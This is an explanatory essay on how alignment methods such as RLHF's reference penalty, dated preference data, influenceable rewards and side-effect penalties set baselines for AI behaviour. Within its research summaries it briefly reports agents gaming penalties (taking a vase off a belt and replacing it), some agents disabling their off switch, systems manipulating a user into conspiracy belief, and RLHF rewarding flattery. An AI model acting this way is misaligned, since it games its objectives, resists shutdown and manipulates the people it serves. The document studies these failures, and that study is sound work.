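Developers have good technical reasons for the penalty. A reward model is trained only on answers that people compared, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Without a penalty, training tends to favour answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as over-optimisation. The penalty also preserves some variety in the model's answers. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51–49 split, where training for reward alone would teach the model to give only the majority's answer.

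*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) relates the penalty to Bayesian inference. The reference model supplies the prior belief, and the rewards supply the evidence used to update it. This makes sense for a question about chemistry, because a model trained on thousands of chemistry texts may be right when a few annotators are wrong. It is less convincing for the student's email to a professor, because how often people write a certain kind of reply is weak evidence that this student should send it.

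These reasons support having a penalty, and a developer can test which weights prevent over-optimisation. They don't show that 90–10 was the right place to start. A developer could first train the reference model to give both answers equally often, then apply the same rewards and penalty. That would fit the preference data equally well, but the trained model would give the second answer 73% of the time instead of 23%. If the answers differ in outlook but not accuracy, choosing between the two starting points is a value judgment.

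Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, designed so that the model's answers split in the same proportions as the reward model's preferences. In their experiments, this reduced a measure of mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model. But a plain bonus for variety also encouraged nonsense, so they applied it only to answers that were likely enough under the reference model. Their alternative therefore still relies on the reference model to filter out nonsense.

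### Where the reward model starts

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model too, so pretraining can affect the scores before the penalty applies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

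To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models in each pair narrowed only during the first third of training. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a reward model built on a third model family, Qwen, differed from the other two.

This is stronger evidence than the survey-based studies of reward models offer, because only the starting model varied. But one-word answers are a narrow test, and the models the researchers trained themselves were small. A large preference dataset may remove some inherited values, but the developer would have to check which ones remain.

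### How much people could lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how badly a training method can serve people on average. They assume each user assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could provide to the average value the trained model provides. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 means it can deliver as little as a third of the possible value. When a penalty or limit keeps the trained model near its reference, they compare it with the best model that stays equally close.

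In the analysis, each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the answer they value more. If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. The bounds below are approximate and apply when $\beta$ is large.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on departures | Distortion when the model must stay near its reference |
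|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least $\beta/2$ | At least $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | At least $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit |

At $\beta=4.6$, the exact formula for Nash learning gives 2.34, and no method can guarantee a better value from one comparison per user. The upper bound for RLHF with no limit on departures is about 5.5.

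Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that people prefer its answers at least half the time, on average, to those of any other permitted model. It does this without giving each answer a single score. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the model always gives that answer, so it would choose A in the example with the spelling mistake. If majorities form a cycle, it mixes answers. In the Paris example with perfectly consistent annotators, it would write about romance 40% of the time, food 40% and art 20%. An exact copy of the food description would share food's 40%. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still shift the mixture. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves that adding a weaker version of a listed model doesn't change the results of a related rule for ranking AI models.

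RLHF does worse because its scores depend on which pairs people compare. Here is a case like the one in the proof by Gölz and colleagues, with $\beta=4.6$:

| Answer | Value to 95% of people | Value to 5% of people | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

X beats Y in 68% of direct comparisons. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y beats Z 5.9% of the time and X only 4.8%, because the small group strongly prefers Y. X gets a higher score than Y if annotators see all three pairs equally often. But if 98 of every 100 answers drawn for comparison are Z, X and Y are compared mostly with Z, so Y gets the higher score.

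That would do no harm if the trained model could give Z, which scores best. But suppose the reference model almost never writes Z and divides its answers evenly between X and Y. The limit on departures then stops the trained model from switching to Z, and RLHF moves it towards Y, which is worth about a quarter as much as X on average. Nash learning would choose X. Gölz and colleagues note that making many copies of Z and sampling all answers evenly would do the same damage. They also prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large when the developer picks the two answers in a pair together rather than independently.

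These are worst cases, not estimates of what users of an actual chatbot lose. The example requires that an answer the reference model hardly ever gives appears in a large share of the comparisons, which could happen if a developer reused comparisons of another model's answers. Developers commonly draw the pairs from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues don't know how large RLHF's distortion can get in that case.

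The guarantee for Nash learning also depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less. In the college-aid example, the 80% of students with high incomes slightly preferred other content, and the remaining 20% had ten times as much at stake in learning about grants. If we rescale those values to run from 0 to 1 and set $\beta=4.6$, the high-income students pick the other content only 61% of the time, and aid information wins 51 to 49. But if they always act on their slight preference, as the original example assumed, the other content wins 80 to 20 and Nash learning leaves out the grants, just as RLHF does.

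Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average user and, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, doesn't extend to particular groups. The paper examines whether a method could offer the guarantee to several overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of ten groups could require solving up to 1,024 learning problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

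## How long old feedback keeps its weight

Preference data can stay in use long after annotators produced it. The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for when a judgment was made, so one from a project's first week counts as much as one from last week. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that people's needs change over time. A beginner who wanted every step explained may want a one-line answer a year later.

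### One answer at two dates

Suppose a graduate asks a chatbot about a job offer, and it advises her to take the first salary the employer names. In an early batch of 1,000 judgments, 70% of annotators prefer this answer to one that tells her to negotiate. In a later batch of the same size, only 40% do. If the developer weights the batches equally, approval is 55%, and the advice to accept scores 0.20 higher. If each newer judgment counts three times, approval is (70 + 3 × 40)/4, or 47.5%. The advice to negotiate then scores 0.10 higher, and training favours it. This change happens whenever a newer judgment counts more than twice as much as an older one.

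Each weighting assumes something about why opinion moved. If annotators learned that employers rarely withdraw an offer over a polite request, the newer judgments are better informed, and even a quarter of the weight is too much for the old batch. If the later annotators were repeating fashionable advice, an average over a long period is a better guide than the latest batch. If the difference is noise, equal weighting is best because it makes the most of the data. Chance alone would almost never produce a 30-point gap between batches this large, but a new labelling firm or a reworded question could.

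More evidence can settle part of this. A developer can ask the original annotators the same question again to see whether people changed their minds or the pool changed. Whether employers withdraw offers is also a factual question. But if people have simply come to care more about pay and less about seeming grateful, how to weight the old and new feedback is a value judgment that more data can't settle.

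### Giving newer judgments more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, object that standard methods treat a shift in opinion as random error. They modify DPO, the method that trains on pairs directly, so that a judgment made at step $t$ has weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value in several of their experiments, a judgment loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps.

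The researchers tested the new method on simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually over 100 steps from those typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted the final country's preferences more than 60% of the time, and the standard methods about 55%. When they instead switched the labels abruptly and late, the gap reached 20 points. When preferences stayed the same, the new method did as well as ordinary DPO. In a simpler simulation, it also learned faster than a method that discarded old data, because the old judgments still carried some information.

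All these tests measured agreement with the newest preferences, so they can't show that the newest preferences should take priority. Son and colleagues acknowledge that they treat present preferences as the most important. In another of their experiments, the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. If the order had been reversed, the same method would have learned to give safety less weight. Their theory also sets $\gamma$ from a limit on how far preferences can drift, and the developer has to know that limit beforehand.

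Tests of personal assistants make similar assumptions. *HorizonBench* (2026) spreads a user's conversations over six months and, if a preference has changed, includes the old one among the wrong answers. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) is more cautious about recent behaviour and treats a brief burst of interest as temporary unless later evidence reinforces it. Either rule seems reasonable for restaurant recommendations, but moral judgments are a harder case.

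### Kidney decisions over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

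When shown the same pair repeatedly, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The rate was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time, not 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often. On the hardest pairs, then, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by flipping coins.

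These figures combine repeats within a session and repeats days apart, so they don't separate people who waver from people who change their minds. To look for change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They also tested how well AI models could predict the answers. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Fresh data wouldn't remove all of this difference, because some of the inconsistency is random. A test that trained models on one session and predicted later ones gives better evidence of change. In three of four such comparisons,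 the models' errors for the most unstable group clearly rose as more questions passed since training.

Participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. A developer should trust the early answers in the first case and the late ones in the second, but can't tell the cases apart from the choices alone. The researchers therefore want developers to ask people for their reasons. Their study was of laypeople's views of imaginary patients over days, not years, so it provides little evidence of how fast feedback on chatbots goes out of date.

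### Ratings after the consequences

A later judgment can be better because the person has seen what happened. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting two ratings of a chatbot's answer, one straight after the conversation and one after the user has had a chance to act on the answer. The team's browser extension asks for the second rating when a related email arrives, such as one about a hotel booking. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

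The researchers tried the extension on eight people for two weeks. Of the 182 conversations it recorded, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. This is thin evidence of a general pattern. Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time even if nothing had changed. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and one participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical.

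The trial showed that people can supply delayed ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so their effect on a model's performance is untested. They also didn't say which rating should count when a user's first and second ratings differ. The case for using the second is strong when the user has discovered a factual error, but weaker if hindsight makes a sensible recommendation look foolish, a possibility the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

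### Preferences that fit bad circumstances

People can also learn from experience to expect too little. Gabriel raises this as an objection to aligning AI with revealed preferences, which a system infers from what people do. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up better off. They ask for less because they wrongly believe they aren't entitled to more. Gabriel concludes that a system that responds to such preferences is acting on compromised data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

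In the salary example, some early annotators may have preferred accepting the first offer because employers had punished people like them for negotiating. A developer who keeps their judgments at full weight would then teach the model to advise the next generation to accept the first offer too. Discounting old data helps if conditions have improved since, but if they have worsened, it gives the most weight to the annotators who are most resigned to accepting what they are offered.

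Gabriel considers using the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. This might correct false beliefs about what they are entitled to. But the developer would have to filter what people actually choose, so the result would no longer come from the data alone. Gabriel adds that a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. An outsider can also easily mistake modest ambition for resignation, and overrule someone who wants a quiet job for good reasons.

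### Feedback the system has shaped

People also adapt to the AI system itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that a platform may learn which emotions keep people engaged and then satisfy wants it has helped to create. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They replace the usual single, fixed reward function with one that can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. The developer then has to choose which version of the person's reward function to use to score the system's actions.

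In their main example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He at first scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's score at each moment loses 100 at the first step, regains it at the second and is ahead from the third, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks pursue roughly this goal. Yet we can't tell from the numbers alone that the influence is bad, because they could be the same for a pupil who hates mathematics until a patient tutor changes her mind.

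| Preferences that count | Reason to use them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | The system gets no direct credit for changing them | It holds people to views they have outgrown |
| Present, at each moment | The person living through a moment can best judge it | It pays to turn people into ones who are easier to please |
| Later | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay |

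In a second example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Some time later, she asks for fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows the plan she made for this situation but overrules what she wants now. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, its best strategy might be to soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt.

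Giving priority to earlier preferences isn't safe either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served that ambition would keep him writing no matter how miserable he became. And if Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the system will work to keep him one.

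Retraining on new feedback may not help, because once Bob has been converted he will ask for more conspiracy theories, which will seem to confirm that the system was right. Carroll and colleagues add that ordinary RLHF resembles the case in the last row of the table. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, which rewards answers that flatter or persuade them.

They compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case no action qualifies. The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each objective can fail, not that it often does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that changing preferences can't be the target for a general assistant,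 and proposes the ideal of a good assistant instead. Someone would still have to decide what that ideal requires in particular cases, such as when Alice orders a burger.

### When a whole population is in the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model learns from people who are learning from the model. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, so both count the same evidence again and again.

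In their mathematical model, $n$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, and each person keeps receiving new, imperfect measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight $\lambda_2$. When confidence travels from the AI to the people and back, it is multiplied by

$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The group becomes more and more certain of whatever the early measurements happened to suggest, and Qiu and colleagues prove that it never settles on the true value. The group does settle on the true value if the number is 1 or below. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

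That threshold is so low because the model has the AI add people's confidence together. If the AI took an average instead, giving each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking works in the opposite direction. The model is also about facts, whereas a question of values may have no true number to miss. The loss there would be the disappearance of other views.

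The researchers simulated 100 people, all played by a small OpenAI model, who consulted an authority that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinion converged near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the results show how lock-in could happen but don't measure how readily real people would defer.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of it in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could examine, as one would expect if newer models were feeding people's opinions back to them. But the trend could also have changed because people used the new versions for different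 things. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that training on user feedback caused the decline.

If following present opinion can entrench it, a developer might try to predict where opinion is going. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author, includes tests for this. The team trained 18 language models on texts from nine centuries, two for each century, to represent people of that time. The project tests whether an alignment method can follow people's changing values, predict the next change, or avoid holding people back when it also influences them.

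A straight-line forecast would take approval of the salary advice from 70% to 40% to 10%, a level no batch has shown. In the ProgressGym tests, the simplest forecast never came first. The best results, which the researchers describe as exploratory, alternated between merely following and a more elaborate forecast. The researchers also say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but their prediction test gives more credit for matching later centuries than earlier ones, which treats later values as better. This is easy to accept for the abolition of slavery, but the same scoring would also reward a method for anticipating a moral decline.

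### The case for old feedback

Old judgments are already paid for, and replacing them is harder than one would expect from the wages alone. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 22 minutes, or roughly seven cents a comparison, though comparing two long chatbot answers would take longer. But only 132 of their 1,410 participants gave valid answers in all five sessions, so a developer who relies on people coming back may end up with a smaller and less typical pool. Discounting old data also makes estimates noisier. With Son and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.95 and 100 equal batches, a weighted average is about as uncertain as one from 39 equally weighted batches. On subjects that rarely come up, a developer may have only old judgments to use.

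Old data also makes a system harder to manipulate. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer both when an older batch of votes is collected and when a newer one is, but an organised campaign fills a quarter of the newer batch with votes against it, so approval there falls to 45%. If the two batches have equal weight, the answer keeps its majority, at 52.5%. If the newer batch is weighted three to one, approval drops to 48.75% and the answer loses. The chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever was talking to it, had no older feedback to offset this kind of manipulation.

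People who rely on a system benefit when it changes slowly. A teacher who has planned a course around how a chatbot explains fractions doesn't want the explanation to change with every batch of feedback. Slow change also means that a passing fashion may end before it has much effect on the system. Judgments from before a model's release are also useful because they record what people thought before that model could influence them, but they are a poor safeguard if an earlier model had already influenced them.

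None of this shows that old and new judgments should count equally. A developer could train mainly on recent feedback and keep the older judgments, with their dates, to measure how much opinion has changed since the model was released.

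## When the present state of the world is taken as the baseline

A developer who wants an AI system to do no damage can use the present state of the world as a baseline, much as they can compare new judgments with old ones. Some methods penalise the system for changing the world, and others treat the way people have arranged the world as evidence of what they want.

### Penalties for changing the world

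Someone who sends a robot across a room won't think to mention every vase it should avoid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for the task:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the robot acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. (The penalty that keeps a language model near its reference model has the same form.) With a suitable $\beta$, the robot walks around a vase, because the detour reduces the task reward only slightly, but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

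The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a system manages a river whose pollution level is 10 and will reach 40 if the system does nothing. The system can prevent the rise by running a filter. If $d$ is simply the difference between two pollution levels, the penalties are:

| Baseline | Pollution in the baseline | Penalty for letting it rise | Penalty for preventing the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
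| Starting state | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Inaction | 40 | 0 | 30 |

Both baselines are natural readings of "leave the world alone", and both fit everything we know about the river. But they lead to opposite behaviour, and since we can't decide which to use by measuring the water further, the choice is a value judgment.

Each baseline also has a known fault. A system that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent other people's changes. If the townspeople were cleaning the river themselves, from 10 towards 0, the system could lower its penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone on its way to its goal. With the starting-state baseline and either of two sophisticated measures of distance, it took the sushi off the belt.

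The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can encourage a system to undo its good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if it stayed on a moving belt. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline and keeping it intact would have kept adding to the penalty. Similarly, a system rewarded for clean water on inspection day might release enough waste the next day to bring the river back to 40.

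A third option, stepwise inaction, compares the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing on its latest step only. Once the vase is safe, breaking it brings a new penalty because the comparison starts from a safe vase. The method has to look ahead to catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a moving belt. It passed both belt tests, but it still penalizes running the filter in the river case. If pollution would rise by 10 in each of three years, the penalty is 10 a year, or 30 in total, the same as under ordinary inaction.

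Stepwise inaction works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so this baseline doesn't penalize it for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the system is running but takes no action or that nobody ever switched it on. Suppose the river system replaced an engineer who used to run the filter. If the system stands idle, pollution reaches 40. If the town had never installed it, the engineer would still be running the filter and pollution would stay at 10. The two definitions of inaction therefore give pollution levels as far apart as those in the two rows of the table.

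The sushi and vase tests are physically almost the same. In both, an object rides along a belt and is gone when it reaches the end. We want the agent to leave the sushi and rescue the vase because we know that a customer wants to eat the sushi and that nobody wants the vase to break. In the experiments, the task reward supplied that knowledge. The researchers also tuned $\beta$ separately for each test, using a measure of good behaviour that the agent never saw. A baseline that performs well here may do worse when the developer doesn't know the right behaviour in advance.

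Undoing one's own changes isn't always a fault either. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again. The starting-state baseline also did best on one test, in which an agent could disable its own off switch. No version with that baseline disabled the switch, but some versions with the inaction baseline did. An idle agent would have been switched off, so staying on left the agent with more options, and those versions didn't penalise an increase in options.

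*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) shows that a penalty on side effects can stop an agent from helping someone when it is the only protection people have. In the simulation, a person is trapped in a water vat that stands on an agent's shortest route to its goal. Without any penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and so freed the person 98.7% of the time. With a penalty for side effects, it freed the person 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised the figure to 99.8%. The simulation is very simple, but the cause of the failure is general. The penalty applied to smashing the vat, which would be a change, but not to leaving the person inside, because the person was already trapped.

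### Reading preferences from the state of the world

A baseline records how things are but not why. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to recover the reasons in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. She has been moving around the room for some time, and most of the ways she could have behaved would have broken the vase. Since it is still intact, the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

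To make this inference, the robot considers many guesses, $\theta$, about what Alice wants. For each guess, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the present state, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(\text{past},s_0\mid\theta)$$

The method then searches for the guess about people's preferences that makes the present state most likely. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it assumes that people choose more reliably when one option is much better for them than another.

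Suppose the vase had a 95% chance of surviving if Alice cares about vases and a 30% chance if she doesn't. A robot that was undecided at first and then sees the vase intact should be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%, confident that she cares. If the vase stands in a corner she never visits, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares. For this reason, in one of the researchers' tests, the robot broke a vase that was on its own route but far from Alice's. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it left the vase intact.

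The inference also requires that behaviour leaves a visible trace. In the room with the vase, the carpet looks the same whether or not Alice has walked on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a different carpet, which is still pristine even though people could have crossed it instead of taking a paved path to the same place. A robot can infer that people have kept off this carpet and that it should too.

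This method can lead a robot to make changes that an impact penalty would discourage. In one test, a toy train was running and one of two spare batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and gave it the second battery. Shah and colleagues also tried impact penalties for comparison. These counted use of the battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop unless its instructions mentioned the train.

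The method would also turn part of the river problem into a factual question about why the pollution level is 10. If the town has paid for a filter for twenty years and the filter has just broken, the level is good evidence that people want clean water, and the system should prevent the rise. If the level is 10 only because a new factory hasn't reached full production, it is weak evidence of what anyone wants.

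But the method assumes that the people whose preferences matter were able to shape the present state. Alice lives alone in her simulated room and can walk wherever she likes. In a town, the present state mostly reflects the wishes of people with money and power. Suppose a robot that plans building work finds a street with no wheelchair ramps. If it treats the residents as one person who arranged the street to suit herself, it will conclude that they don't want ramps. If it knows that the wheelchair users among them could never have afforded to build any, the missing ramps, like the vase in the corner, provide no evidence about what those residents want. The robot can't tell which model of the town to use by looking at the street. Even if everyone had some influence, some residents may have asked for little because they didn't expect to get more.

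Shah and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They gave the robot a full description of how its world works and a list of the features that might matter, which nobody could do for a real town. The method would also miss things people want but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air. The inferred preferences usually favour keeping things as they are, whereas an instruction usually requires a change. The researchers combined the inferred preferences with the instruction by adding them with an adjustable weight, but suggest that the robot could instead ask Alice about the conflict.

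### How people judge the status quo

Even when people are asked directly which state of the world they prefer, so that nothing has to be inferred, their answers can depend on which option they believe to be the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and could invest it in four ways. When none of the four was the current investment, 32% chose municipal bonds. When the inheritance was already in municipal bonds, 47% kept them, and when it was in something else, only 21% switched to them. The instructions said that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant.

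Another question was close to the river example. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and all of them received the same figures on demand. They differed only in what they read about an earlier drought:

| Previous commissioner's allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Students' average allocation |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
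| 300,000 | 200,000 |

A student might reasonably have treated the earlier figure as a hint about what works, so this isn't clearly a mistake. Some of the evidence from real decisions is ambiguous in the same way. Longstanding Harvard employees were two to four times as likely as new employees of the same age to have the university's oldest main health plan. Many probably never reconsidered their choice, but some may have wanted to keep a doctor they knew. Reasons like these are harder to find for the investment question. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original decisions with about 600 Americans and found the effect in three, including the investments, but not clearly in the fourth, the choice of a car's colour.

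A developer who asks residents how much pollution they would accept should expect their answers to depend on whether the question gives the river's current pollution level, 10, or the level it is heading for, 40.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect an unjustified preference for the present. They apply it to people who think raising human intelligence would be bad, even by a safe method. If these people also think lowering it would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Few levels can be better than those on either side, so it would be surprising if we were already at one of them.

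The starting-state penalty on the river fails this test because it is 5 whether pollution rises from 10 to 15 or falls from 10 to 5, as if 10 were ideal. A developer could penalize only increases, but that change depends on the judgment that pollution is bad, so the developer would no longer simply be deferring to the present state.

The present level sometimes passes the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings. Defenders of the status quo can meet the test's challenge by giving a reason of this kind. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they can also meet it in another way, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think.

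Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with objections about the cost and risk of change. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount, so people take the therapy and stay as intelligent as they were. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to pour in more poison to prevent this. They conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even if there had never been any poison.

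In the story, two meanings of "status quo" conflict. One is the present level, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline, and the other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which corresponds to the inaction baseline. People who take the therapy preserve the present level, while people who refuse to add poison preserve the course of events without intervention.

Bostrom and Ord say the double test already accounts for the costs of change. It does account for costs that follow from being more intelligent, such as rewriting school courses, but not for the cost of the intervention itself. Suppose the therapy costs 6, avoiding the loss of intelligence is worth 10, and the later gain is worth 4. Paying 6 to avoid losing 10 makes sense, and so does keeping the extra 4 when it arrives for nothing, but paying 6 just to gain 4 does not. This omission matters little in their example, because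 they assume the therapy is cheap, but it would matter for a town deciding whether to buy a filter.

### Whether some default is unavoidable

Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that nearly every real decision includes the option of doing nothing or sticking with an earlier choice. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related point famous in *Nudge* (2008). Whoever runs a cafeteria has to put some food first, and its position affects what people eat, so every layout influences people.

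This is largely true of AI systems too. The developer of the river system can avoid choosing a baseline by leaving out the impact penalty, but the system will then give pollution no weight unless another part of the reward covers it. The developer can have the system ask residents what they want, but must still decide what it does while it waits and how it treats people who don't reply. If the water is getting dirtier in the meantime, running the filter and leaving it off both have consequences.

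Some defaults can still be better than others, and people can still be responsible for the ones they choose. A cafeteria manager has to put something first, but can explain why it is fruit and not cake. Some defaults may also matter very little. If the filter costs almost nothing and everyone wants clean water, the developer can run it while waiting for replies and needs only a short justification.

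### Good reasons to leave things alone

The status quo often deserves some deference, most of all because existing arrangements can contain knowledge that nobody has written down. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that a person who has forgotten why she made a choice can still presume that she had a reason. How far to trust an arrangement depends on the process that produced it. Bostrom and Ord make this point about evolution. It probably got the ratio of heart size to body size about right, since a heart still does the job it evolved for. But it also gave us a taste for sugar that helped when food was scarce and harms us now that it is plentiful. A developer who keeps an old rule can likewise ask what it was for, whether anyone would have noticed if it had failed, and whether conditions have changed.

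Change also has disadvantages, and a developer can estimate many of them. The United States keeps its own units of measurement, although few people doubt that metric ones are better, because switching would be expensive. But the expense comes once and the benefits continue, so a switch that costs $100 and saves $10 a year pays for itself in ten years. If a developer rewrites its instructions to annotators, new judgments may not be comparable with old ones. That is a good reason to wait if the new wording is only slightly better, but not if the old wording misled people.

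People who have planned around the present state also have a claim. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it. If a system has kept the river clean for ten years and a family has opened a swimming school there, letting pollution return to the level in the inaction baseline would ruin them. Their plans are a reason to protect the river as it is now, and a reason against using a baseline that treats its clean water as a deviation. However, a factory owner may also have planned on dumping waste for free. The town can give the owner time to adjust, or compensation, without letting the dumping continue for ever.

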